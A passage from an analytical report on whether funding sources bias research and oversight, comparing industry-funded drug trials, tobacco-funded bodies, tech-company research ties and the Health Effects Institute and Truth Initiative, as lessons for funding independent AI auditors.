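I find both accounts plausible, and both can be true. Private information could help a rating agency tell strong borrowers from weak ones while fees push up the ratings of its most valuable clients. In the formula for audit quality, payment by the client may raise the chance of discovering a problem and lower the chance of reporting it. The better chance of discovery is a serious argument for having AI companies pay their own auditors, because access is so scarce in AI. The argument is much weaker if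 the law or a contract can guarantee access without giving the company control over the fee.

### Drug trials and passive smoking

Medicine has by far the largest body of evidence on whether funding affects research findings. In 2017, Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

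Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 76 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality for the 1.27 figure and low quality for the 1.34 figure. The data on harmful side effects were too limited to support a conclusion.

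Sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard checks for bias, such as how they randomized patients and whether they reported results selectively. They did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). A reviewer using the usual checklist would have passed them.

The bias could have entered earlier. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak rival and then run the trial impeccably. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the routes the reviewers considered possible, from how the sponsor frames the question to "spin" in the conclusions. Sponsored studies were less likely than others to have conclusions that agreed with their results, which is some evidence of spin.

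Industry-funded trials may produce more favorable results partly because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. This would happen even if every researcher were honest, but it doesn't explain conclusions that go beyond the results.

Mixed funding might make findings slightly less favorable to the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of those that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Every trial in this comparison had some industry money, so it doesn't show how fully independent research would differ. The gap may also exist because mixed funding goes to riskier projects.

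The tobacco industry provides a more extreme case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who was later the senior author of the Cochrane review, published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference.

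Review articles summarize existing research, so these authors were answering much the same question with much the same evidence available. Biased questions therefore can't explain most of the gap. But the study can't show whether tobacco money changed the authors' minds or went to people who already doubted the danger.

Which of these happened matters a lot to someone designing a watchdog, though it makes no difference to a reader misled by the articles. A contract that forbids the payer to interfere with researchers protects them from pressure after they are hired, but it doesn't help if the payer hired them for their opinions.

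### Research on technology companies

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products, and are also a major source of funding for the field. Drug and tobacco companies mostly lacked this advantage.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether their authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified them from the article itself in only 20%. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

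The 49% includes some weak connections. An article counts if a single co-author recently wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the article is about Facebook. But the public records the researchers relied on also miss a lot of funding. When the researchers checked those records against journal editors' résumés, they found that the records captured only 14% of the editors' years of company funding.

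The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A social media company would presumably prefer scientists to study its users' mistakes rather than its product's design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that funding caused this pattern. Researchers who already study users may find it easier to work with the companies.

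*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

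Commercial interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the figure for the universities was only 6%, which suggests that researchers who don't work for AI companies neglect the same subjects. Strauss and colleagues largely blame commercial interests, but they also offer another explanation, that only the companies can see how people use their models in practice. Outside researchers would then avoid these subjects because they lack the data, whoever pays their salaries.

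Other recent work measures industry funding but not its effect on findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. This increase doesn't mean that the funded papers are wrong.

Bias in which questions get studied is harder to detect than bias in the answers. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could expose a false reading by measuring the same chimney again, but repeating a measurement would not reveal a study that nobody ran. Biased questions can also produce biased answers, as when a drug company tests its drug against a weak rival, so the two kinds of bias are hard to separate even in a field with thousands of studies.

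None of these studies tested whether the source of payment affects audits of AI companies, and the Gujarat experiment would be difficult to repeat with so few companies. Six signed the White House accord. If researchers randomly gave three of them assigned auditors and let the other three choose their own, there would be a one in twenty chance that all three companies with assigned auditors received more accurate reports than the other three, even if assignment had no effect. Researchers could get a larger sample by randomizing auditors across individual models or tests. They would also need something like a backcheck, in which a second team with the same access repeats some of the first team's work.

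## Why was one industry-funded research institute trusted and others not?

An institute that pays for research can shield scientists from its funders or make the funders' influence harder to see. Three American institutes that relied on industry money earned very different reputations. Cigarette makers paid for the Council for Tobacco Research from 1954 until a settlement closed it, and it later featured in a racketeering judgment against them. The cigarette company Philip Morris International (PMI) began funding the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. The foundation promised independence but never gained the trust of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Both the companies and the agency trusted it enough to ask it to check the science behind a disputed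 clean-air rule.

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | Tobacco companies and their public relations adviser | PMI and Derek Yach, an anti-smoking campaigner | The EPA and vehicle makers |
| Who appointed the board? | The companies | The foundation itself, under bylaws that kept tobacco companies out | The EPA and the main industry sponsors had to agree on it |
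| Who chose the studies? | A board of scientists for most, the companies' lawyers for some | The foundation, within a field set by its agreement with PMI | A committee of scientists, subject to the board's final approval |
| Who could publish? | The scientists, but the companies saw some papers first | The foundation and its grantees | The scientists, and HEI also publishes every result |
| How long was the money promised? | The companies paid for about four decades | Twelve years, but PMI cut the payments | Five years at a time |

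### The Council for Tobacco Research

By late 1953, at least five published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies responded in 1954 by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They worked with John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science and use it to sow doubt rather than shun it.

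Hill & Knowlton's staff laid out the plan in memos that Congressman Henry Waxman released forty years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Defends Tobacco Research Group* (1994) quotes one memo that describes the underlying purpose as "reassurance of the public". The firm wanted the word "research" in the committee's name, a director with a national reputation in medicine, and an advisory board of "men whose integrity is beyond question". Honest advisers helped the companies by making everything else the committee did more believable.

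The council publicly promised that a Scientific Advisory Board would select independent scientists, who would have "complete scientific freedom" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*). By 1994 the council had awarded more than $220 million to over 1,380 projects. The University of Minnesota alone had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for it since 1956, the Minnesota Daily reported. Much of this may have been good science, but the companies could still benefit by funding friendly scientists and research that didn't threaten them.

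In May 1994 the council's chairman, James Glenn, admitted to Congress that the council had bypassed its advisory board to fund "special projects". Industry lawyers had requested these projects because the research might help them in future lawsuits. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3* reproduces the listing for one of them, a method for measuring people's exposure to tobacco smoke in the air, with a budget of $855,000, more than five times the council's average grant.

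According to the legal findings quoted in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, this arrangement also let the companies read a scientist's paper before it went to a journal or a regulator, and gave them some say in what came out. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, then cited these scientists in press releases as if they were independent.

Much of this became public through the industry's own documents. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used documents, some from an anonymous source, from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. It found that lawyers had helped select the projects and that scientific merit had played little role, contrary to the industry's public claims.

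Whoever leaks documents can pick the most damaging ones, but this evidence could be checked because the federal government sued the companies and obtained their files through the court. In its proposed findings, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) said that the companies approved the special projects their lawyers recommended. This was only one side's case, but the judge largely accepted the government's account of the industry and devoted a whole part of the opinion to joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers" (Kessler, 2006, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). The court's later summary cites over 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal racketeering enterprise (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*). An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in 2009, according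 to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

Glenn argued that most of the council's scientists had complete freedom, and that the council handled the lawyers' projects only because it had experience administering grants. The first claim may well be true. But at the same hearing Glenn told Congress that smoking doesn't cause cancer, thirty years after the US Surgeon General's report said it did. Even if the scientists were free, four decades of their work had not changed the council's position.

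The tobacco companies built the council for public relations and controlled its budget, its appointments and the research topics they cared about. Calling it "captured" would be slightly misleading, since it was never independent. The 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and the states created the anti-smoking group now called the Truth Initiative and required the council and two similar bodies to dissolve. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* adds that the 2006 judgment banned US-based tobacco companies from re-creating those bodies in form or function.

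The council's reputation also hurt scientists who had done honest work with tobacco money. In 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* urged medical schools and individual researchers to refuse the industry's funding. Two American Lung Association journals stopped accepting industry-funded papers, as Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

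The ban on new research bodies did not cover PMI, because PMI had not been a party to the American litigation, although its parent company had. In September 2017, PMI pledged $80 million a year for twelve years to a new foundation to fund research on ending smoking. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had earlier written that academics no longer had an excuse to be naive about tobacco companies' intentions.

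On paper, this foundation was far more independent than the council. Tobacco Asia reported at the time that the foundation's bylaws and grant terms kept the industry out of its governance and funding decisions. It would set its own research agenda, own its data and be free to publish. Yach said these rules met published criteria for accepting tobacco money responsibly. Joanna Cohen, the lead author of those criteria, disagreed. In a 2021 BMJ post, *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, Cohen and several other tobacco researchers argued that the foundation had by then become even less independent.

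The main weaknesses were in the pledge agreement with PMI, which covered research subjects and funding. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) points out that the agreement tied the funding to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which usually means moving smokers to less harmful products such as e-cigarettes. PMI sells such products. Studies of higher taxes or plain packaging, which might simply reduce sales, fell outside the main purpose. PMI had therefore chosen the field before the foundation awarded its first grant, and the bylaws couldn't change that.

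In 2020 PMI and the foundation changed their agreement so that it promised the foundation freedom from "improper influence" rather than from PMI's influence. They also added a clause stating that nothing in the agreement or the bylaws stopped the foundation from exchanging information with PMI. These changes removed a rule that would have forbidden PMI from giving the foundation instructions, though they don't prove that PMI gave any.

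The money was less secure than a twelve-year pledge suggests. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* uses tax returns to show that PMI's payments fell from $80 million a year to $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022. The cuts gave the foundation a strong reason to keep its only donor happy, though nobody has shown that PMI meant them as punishment.

Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 documents and other items. One of their clearest examples is a 2020 special issue of the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today*. Grantees or staff of the foundation wrote all nine articles, most of which recommended harm reduction. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial ties to the foundation, which the journal had not declared. The publisher later attached a warning about the editorial process to every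 article. The foundation also invited one of its grantees to review an article it had funded. The review was entirely positive and did not mention the connection.

The foundation also spent heavily on things other than science. Cohen and the other critics calculated that it spent almost a third of its $80 million budget in 2019 on salaries, public relations and legal fees. Only about one in six of that year's grantees appeared to be based at an academic institution.

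The study by Legg and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because it had no comparison group. They checked the foundation's conduct against a list of tactics that companies have used to influence science. Recommending less harmful products is on the list, but a researcher who sincerely favors e-cigarettes and has never taken tobacco money would do that too. Anna Gilmore, one of the study's authors, leads the research group that runs Tobacco Tactics and has long opposed the tobacco industry. Legg and colleagues do not claim that the foundation meant to serve PMI. The undeclared ties are more damaging, because they are a problem whatever one thinks of e-cigarettes.

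In a 2021 lawsuit, a former employee alleged that the foundation was coordinating with the industry. The two sides settled within six months, so no court ruled on the claim.

Yach's defense was that PMI and public health had a "confluence of interest" rather than a conflict, because both wanted less harm from smoking. He also argued that people should not shun research because of who paid for it. If smokers who switch to e-cigarettes live longer, PMI can indeed profit while the public benefits. But the two interests conflict when the best policy is for people to buy less nicotine of any kind, and a foundation that PMI pays to study switching is badly placed to find those cases.

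Many institutions refused to deal with the foundation before it had produced much research. In 2017 the WHO said that it would not partner with the foundation and that governments should not either. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it, according to *Heated tobacco products*. BRAC, a large development charity in Bangladesh, later said it would return its grant. Boycotts like these can make a funder less independent, because the scientists still willing to apply are likely to be those who mind tobacco money least. Several of the foundation's grantees had taken tobacco money before.

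The foundation broke with PMI in the autumn of 2023 under a new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, who had been a senior tobacco-control official at the American Cancer Society. PMI paid a final $122.5 million, on top of $17.5 million that July, and ended the pledge. Douglas said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away" (quoted in Vaping Post, 2024). The last payment equalled seven years of funding at the 2022 rate, but only about eighteen months at the original rate. In all, PMI paid about $407 million of the $960 million it had promised.

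In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It maintains that it was entirely independent even while PMI funded it, and it now has a formal policy of refusing money from makers of tobacco and recreational nicotine. Douglas told Asian Trader that the foundation would look for new funders outside the industry.

The foundation has found hardly any new donors. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that the only new donation on its 2025 tax return was for $5,585. The foundation supports itself from a portfolio, mostly of corporate bonds, that it bought with PMI's money. The portfolio brought in about $5.7 million in 2025, but total assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million. At that pace they would last roughly eight more years. Douglas left in a restructuring in June 2025, and the new president is Heidi Goldstein, who helped run the foundation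 while PMI was still funding it. The bylaws do not forbid tobacco money, so a future board could drop the policy against it.

PMI can no longer cut Global Action's budget, and some respected organizations take Global Action's grants, including the Urban Institute, a research group in Washington, and Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York. The WHO still advises governments to stay away from it. Although a funder can give up control of the money in one day, Global Action kept its field of study, much of its leadership and its old grants from the years when PMI funded it.

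### The Health Effects Institute

The EPA and vehicle companies launched HEI in 1980 to settle a dispute, and they shared its costs. Changes to the Clean Air Act in 1977 had required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on bad terms, and the result was what Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, calls "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. HEI came out of discussions between the EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives.

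The EPA and the vehicle makers both had a reason to want HEI to be impartial, because each would have ignored its studies if it had favored the other. The tobacco companies had no partner like the EPA, and the public was much easier to mislead than a regulator with its own scientists.

The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on HEI's board, so neither can fill it with allies. They chose Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired, as its first chair. The board appoints the members of two committees of scientists, and the sponsors have no vote.

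The research committee invites proposals, picks the best in open competition and oversees the work. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award records, the board gives final approval to each grant after reviewing how the committee made its choice. When a study is finished, a separate review committee examines it, so the scientists who chose the project don't judge the result. The review committee writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the study.

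The sponsors do influence which subjects HEI studies. HEI consults them when it writes a strategic plan every five years, and they renew their funding on the same cycle. But unlike PMI, neither the EPA nor the vehicle makers set the field of research alone, and the EPA can ask HEI to study a question that the vehicle makers would rather avoid.

HEI's researchers can publish in any journal. They must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, whether or not it found anything, and HEI publishes all of these reports. This makes it hard to hide an unwelcome result. HEI can also inspect the underlying data.

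HEI takes no positions on policy, even though it exists to inform policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared that if HEI took a position, people would read its later findings as an attempt to support that position. The drawback is that HEI can't object when a government ignores its work. By contrast, the tobacco-funded foundation's grantees argued against restrictions on e-cigarettes, and the foundation, under its new name, filed a brief in a Supreme Court case about them.

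*Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early GAO review requested by Congress, assessed HEI favorably at a time when it was receiving money from the EPA and 24 vehicle and engine makers. EPA and industry officials considered its research credible and objective. The EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar and rated at least 44% of the work as highly relevant to current policy questions. GAO found no reason to stop the funding, though it suggested more open dialogue between HEI and the EPA to increase the number of relevant projects. HEI had completed only 4 projects by then and had 49 underway, so the review is better evidence of its procedures than of how it would handle unwelcome findings.

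HEI faced a harder test in the late 1990s. Two large studies, the Harvard Six Cities study and one by the American Cancer Society, had found that people in places with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. The EPA based strict new air standards on them in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers doubted that the studies were reliable, and the EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis. HEI's team got complete access to the data while keeping participants' identities private. In 2000 it reported that the original findings held up.

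This answer was costly for engine makers because it strengthened the case for regulating emissions. The vehicle makers kept funding HEI anyway, and Cox remained chair until 2001. In 2010, HEI published a review that affected its sponsors even more directly, finding strong evidence that traffic pollution worsens asthma in children. In 2025, it still listed 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota. HEI has a much better record than either tobacco-funded body of publishing findings that hurt its sponsors' interests and surviving.

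HEI's structure may not be the only reason for its good record. In 1980 vehicle makers had nothing like the tobacco industry's history of deception, whereas people would have distrusted any institute backed by PMI from the start. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the industry. But Cohen's criteria set out conditions under which tobacco money might be acceptable, which suggests that structure mattered to at least some of the foundation's critics.

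HEI also never faced the main problem of an AI watchdog, which is getting access to a product that its maker controls. HEI's scientists can measure the air beside a road without a carmaker's permission, and the data for the reanalysis came from researchers at Harvard and the American Cancer Society. An AI watchdog can learn from HEI how to protect the choice of studies and the publication of results from the companies that pay, but little about how to examine a product when it needs the maker's permission.

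### HEI's finances

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the institute's funding as typically balanced between the EPA and the vehicle industry, but the balance has shifted toward industry. EPA grants for HEI's core research on air pollution fell from $4.3 million in the financial year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the next, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all of that industry money counts toward the core program, industry's share of the program's funding rose from 55% to 70%.

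Part of the fall may be due to timing, since one five-year plan was ending and the next was about to begin. A new EPA grant started in September 2025 and provides $15 million over five years. Even with that $3 million a year, industry would still provide about 64% of the core funding.

The EPA did not reduce its total spending on HEI. Its contracts for energy research, chiefly on oil and gas drilling, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, and HEI's overall revenue went up slightly. But the energy contracts pay for a separate program and can't replace a balanced contribution to research on vehicle emissions.

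No single carmaker could do HEI much damage by leaving. Vehicle and engine makers each contribute less than $280,000 on average, about 2% of HEI's revenue, though the largest companies may pay more. The EPA, however, is a single funder whose priorities change with the government, so one decision could remove the half of the funding that was meant to balance the industry's.

HEI has small financial reserves. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025. The whole decline in the second year was in money that donors had restricted to particular purposes, and some of it may be planned spending on projects already underway. Unrestricted funds grew slightly that year, to $2.1 million, enough to keep HEI running for roughly seven weeks at its spending rate of about $15.7 million a year.

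## How did the Truth Initiative stay independent of the tobacco companies?

The Truth Initiative, called the American Legacy Foundation until 2015, is an American charity that tries to keep young people from smoking. Tobacco companies funded it under a 1998 settlement, and it spent much of their money on advertisements about their misconduct. One of the companies went to court to shut it down. The charity survived mainly because the companies had no say in who ran it and because it saved about half of what they paid. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, it could run for several years without new funding.

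### The 1998 settlement

The Master Settlement Agreement ended lawsuits in which American states sought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Forty-six states signed it in November 1998 with the four largest cigarette makers: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had settled separately. Smaller manufacturers could join later.

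The companies denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states gave up their claims. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (California Attorney General) also bans cartoons, billboards, branded merchandise and marketing aimed at young people. Consent decrees in each state made such rules enforceable in court. The companies also had to keep documents from earlier lawsuits online until June 2010.

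Those documents let the foundation quote the tobacco companies' internal memos without asking the companies for access, which AI evaluators have to negotiate for. The foundation also helped to keep the documents public. *The Truth About American Legacy* (2009), Youth Today's investigation of the foundation's spending, records a payment of $4.7 million to the University of California, San Francisco, which houses millions of pages of the documents.

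### The foundation's rules

Under the settlement, the tobacco companies choose none of the foundation's eleven directors. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the National Governors' Association and the National Conference of State Legislatures each choose two of their own members. Those six choose the other five, who must be experts in fields such as medicine, child psychology and public health.

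The four companies owed the foundation $25 million a year for ten years, with no deductions. They also owed it $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. After the first year, the education payments rose with inflation and fell if the companies shipped fewer cigarettes, so a campaign that reduced smoking would also reduce its own funding.

In return, the foundation had to accept limits on what it could do and say. It may not lobby or take part in politics, so it can't campaign for higher cigarette taxes. Its education money may pay only for messages about the "addictiveness, health effects, and social costs" of tobacco, and not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person, company or government agency.

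The companies therefore gave up most of the five controls when they signed. They couldn't choose a director, demand to see a draft, or cut the scheduled payments over an ad they disliked. But they kept a limit on the foundation's speech and a condition on the money due after 2003.

### The market-share condition

From April 2004, the original companies would owe the foundation another $300 million every year, with no end date. They would owe it only if manufacturers that had signed the settlement held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market in the previous year.

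They passed that level almost immediately. A Wall Street Journal article reposted in *Legacy Funding to End in 2003* (Godshall, 2001) explains how the settlement helped them. The big companies had raised wholesale prices by nearly 80%, so small factories with old machinery could undercut them, some selling packs for as little as $1. Small companies' share of the market grew from 1% in 1997 to nearly 4%. Christine Gregoire, the Washington state attorney general, who had helped draft the settlement, said "It didn't occur to us" that newcomers could gain so much.

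NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023) lists the signatories' combined market share as 96.2% in 1999 and 91.6% in 2003, the first year the 99.05% threshold applied. Their share stayed below that threshold every year through 2022, so they never owed the $300 million.

The condition also gave the big companies a reason not to win back the last 1% of the market. According to the Journal's figures, 1% was about 4.2 billion cigarettes, or 21 million cartons, and Philip Morris made a profit of about $4.66 on each carton. At that rate, winning back the 1% would have earned the companies about $98 million a year but cost them $300 million in payments to the foundation.

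Brown & Williamson even made two-thirds of the discount cigarettes sold by Star Scientific, the largest company outside the settlement. It said it did this to earn extra money and denied trying to undermine the settlement. Ending the foundation's payments was probably not much of a motive, because companies outside the settlement held over 8% of the market by 2003, far more than the signatories needed to lose for the payments to stop. Still, the drafters had made the foundation's future depend on its funders' market share, which they could influence and it could not.

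### From payments to an endowment

The foundation received its last large payment, $307.9 million, in March 2003. Its president, Cheryl Healton, publicly urged the companies to keep paying voluntarily. Philip Morris's parent company replied that it had met its obligations and pointed to the billions it had recently paid the states, Youth Today reported.

The foundation had prepared for this by saving about half of its settlement payments, more than the third its board had ordered. It spent around $158 million a year out of $309 million. Its assets reached $986 million in 2003 and $1.156 billion in June 2008. Meanwhile, its spending on the ad campaign fell from $125 million in the financial year 2001 to $65 million in 2005.

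Some critics told Youth Today that the foundation was trying too hard to perpetuate itself. It had bought two office buildings in Washington and invested in hedge funds, and Healton's salary had more than doubled to $570,000. A former anti-tobacco activist said nobody had told the foundation to exist forever. Gregory Connolly, a public health professor at Harvard, replied that smoking had been around for over 100 years and wouldn't go away in 10.

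Because it saved money, the foundation bought far less advertising in its first years than it could have. But if it had spent everything, it would have had to rely on about $32 million a year from two smaller settlement funds after 2003, and on donations after 2008.

In 2003 one of Truth Initiative's vice presidents said that the savings would keep its programs running "in perpetuity". This now looks unlikely. Its net assets fell from $653.7 million in June 2023 to $576.2 million in June 2025, according to its *Financial Report* (2025). In the year to June 2025 it spent $106.7 million, including $63.7 million on public education and $8.6 million on its research institute. Its investments earned $58.9 million that year, a return of about 10%, but its net assets still fell by $27.6 million.

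The foundation also had about $20 million in other income that year, including a one-time settlement payment of $8 million. Without that payment, its investments would have to earn about $94 million a year, or 16% of its net assets, to cover its costs. If they earned 5% and its spending and remaining income stayed the same, the money would last a little over seven years. The 4% spending rate that Wallsten assumes for an AI institute would allow the foundation to spend only $23 million a year from its assets.

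The board can slow the decline by spending less, and no tobacco company can speed it up.

### Lorillard's attempt to shut it down

The companies asked for the vilification clause because of an ad from an earlier anti-smoking campaign run by Florida, also called "truth". The ad showed a mock awards ceremony. Tobacco won the prize for most deaths in a year, beating murder and suicide, while Hitler, Stalin and tobacco executives applauded.

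The foundation then hired the director of Florida's campaign and its main advertising agency. Research cited by the Delaware Supreme Court supported Florida's approach, finding that ads about the industry's manipulative marketing worked best on rebellious teenagers, who were the most likely to start smoking. The clause therefore restricted the kind of ad that seemed most likely to work.

In February 2000 the foundation pulled two television ads after the companies objected. One showed young people piling up body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters, and the foundation later ran it repeatedly during that year's Olympics.

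The dispute with Lorillard began in July 2001 over a radio ad called "Dog Walker". In the ad, a caller offers to sell Lorillard dog urine, which contains urea, a chemical that companies put in cigarettes. Lorillard first threatened to sue for defamation and unfair business practices, then said the ad broke the settlement. On January 18, 2002, it gave notice that it would sue, and a spokesman suggested it might do so in 46 states.

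The settlement required Lorillard to wait 30 days before suing, but the foundation hadn't signed it and could sue immediately. On February 13 the foundation asked a Delaware court to rule that its ads were permitted. Lorillard filed its own suit six days later, accusing the foundation of "a campaign of offensive statements", according to California Healthline's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. Sues Foundation Over ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign*. Lorillard wanted the court to make the foundation return the $1.4 billion it had received from the industry, according to Chief Marketer's *Anti-Tobacco Lawsuit Escalates*.

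In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided that Lorillard could enforce the settlement against the foundation. Each side then chose ten ads for the court to judge. Lorillard argued that vilifying someone means lowering their standing, a definition that would have covered almost any ad about the industry's conduct. The foundation argued that the word means an extremely intense attack that contains untruths.

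The court ruled for the foundation in August 2005. In *American Legacy Foundation v. Lorillard Tobacco Company* (available on FindLaw), the judge held that vilification is much stronger than disparagement. Truth and a humorous tone were relevant, but neither was a complete defense. A "personal attack" had to concern private characteristics and identify a particular person or company.

The foundation did not win on every point. "Dog Walker" named Lorillard, and the judge would probably have called it a personal attack if Lorillard's lawyer had not dropped that argument. The judge also found that the foundation's website had broken the rule. Visitors could fill in the blanks in a form letter and email it to named tobacco executives, and many wrote obscenities. But Lorillard had blocked the emails for less than $1,000 and the foundation had removed the feature, so the court awarded Lorillard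 nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in July 2006, although it disagreed with some of the reasoning. According to Justia's *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. American Legacy Foundation*, the court used dictionaries to define vilification as a denunciation that is "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous". It held that an ad could break the rule by attacking tobacco companies collectively, even without naming one. It found the foundation's ads acceptable because they drew attention to facts that Lorillard did not dispute, usually in a friendly or helpful tone. The court also rejected the foundation's argument that only the states could enforce its rules.

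The foundation published material that the tobacco companies that funded it hated, yet their smaller annual payments continued until 2008 and Healton was still president in 2009. This is strong evidence that the foundation was independent in practice.

But the clause had changed the foundation's ads before any judge interpreted it. A law firm rated each draft by the risk that it would break the settlement, and counted a one in three chance as high. The foundation dropped at least four high-risk ads and toned down others. In one, it changed a claim that the tobacco industry kills a third of its customers into a claim about tobacco products. In another, it changed "incriminating" documents to "embarrassing" ones. In the formula for audit quality, the clause lowered the chance of reporting, even though Lorillard lost in court.

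A clause like this would be more dangerous for an auditor, who has to name the company and describe its failures, than for an advertiser, who can blame "Big Tobacco" and joke about it. The Supreme Court's definition of a personal attack includes being "fiercely or severely critical" and doesn't require the criticism to be false, so a harsh but accurate audit might break a similar clause. If a funding agreement must limit speech, it would be safer to forbid only false statements and let someone other than the funder enforce the limit.

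### Did the ads reduce smoking?

The best-known evaluation of the "truth" campaign, published in 2005, tested for a dose-response relationship, in which young people exposed to more of the ads would be less likely to smoke. SHOOTonline, an advertising trade publication that supported the campaign, reported that the researchers found one in the campaign's first two years. The researchers credited the campaign with speeding up the decline in youth smoking by 22%, which meant about 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002. By this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the decline would have happened without the ads.

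Comparing teenagers who saw many of the campaign's ads with those who saw few is better than comparing smoking before and after the campaign, because cigarette prices rose steeply for both groups in the same years. But nobody assigned the ads at random, so the teenagers who saw more of them may have differed in other ways.

The foundation also cited the fall in teen smoking from 36% in 1997 to below 22% in 2003. This is weak evidence, because the decline began before the foundation existed. Teen smoking then stayed at around 22% for several years while the foundation spent less on ads. We would expect this if the ads had worked, but the decline could also have stalled because the effect of the price increases had worn off.

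Research on other campaigns was less encouraging. In a 2002 article quoted by Youth Today, researchers at Brown University found mixed results for media campaigns aimed at young people, particularly small local ones, but saw strong potential in them.

Michael Siegel, a public health professor, criticized the foundation for funding research to bolster its claims of success. His concern is fair even if the research was sound, because a charity that pays for studies of its own work has much the same conflict of interest as a company that pays its auditor.

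### Who watched the foundation?

Siegel was one of the few outsiders who followed the foundation's finances closely. Youth Today found that nobody outside the foundation had a duty to oversee it. A lawyer for NAAG said the courts supervising the tobacco settlements had never had jurisdiction over it, which left only the board to govern it. In 2009 the board had two empty seats and no sitting state governor. The foundation had also lent Healton almost $1 million to buy a house and had sponsored a series of charity galas.

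The best reply to this objection is that associations of public officials fill six of the eleven board seats from their own members, so the board can't simply reappoint itself. Those officials answer to voters or to the people who appointed them. The foundation's finances also weren't secret, since Youth Today took many of its figures from the foundation's tax returns.

That reply answers the charge that the foundation belonged to its managers better than it answers the charge of waste, because directors with demanding public jobs may not examine expenses closely. The foundation defended Healton's salary as about the median for large philanthropies, but a survey of private foundations with more than $1 billion in assets found a median of $451,391, well below $570,000.

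Lorillard, which wanted to close the foundation, tried harder than any other outsider to hold it to its rules. A public auditor with power to review the foundation's expenses, but not its ads, could have answered the critics without giving the tobacco companies any influence.

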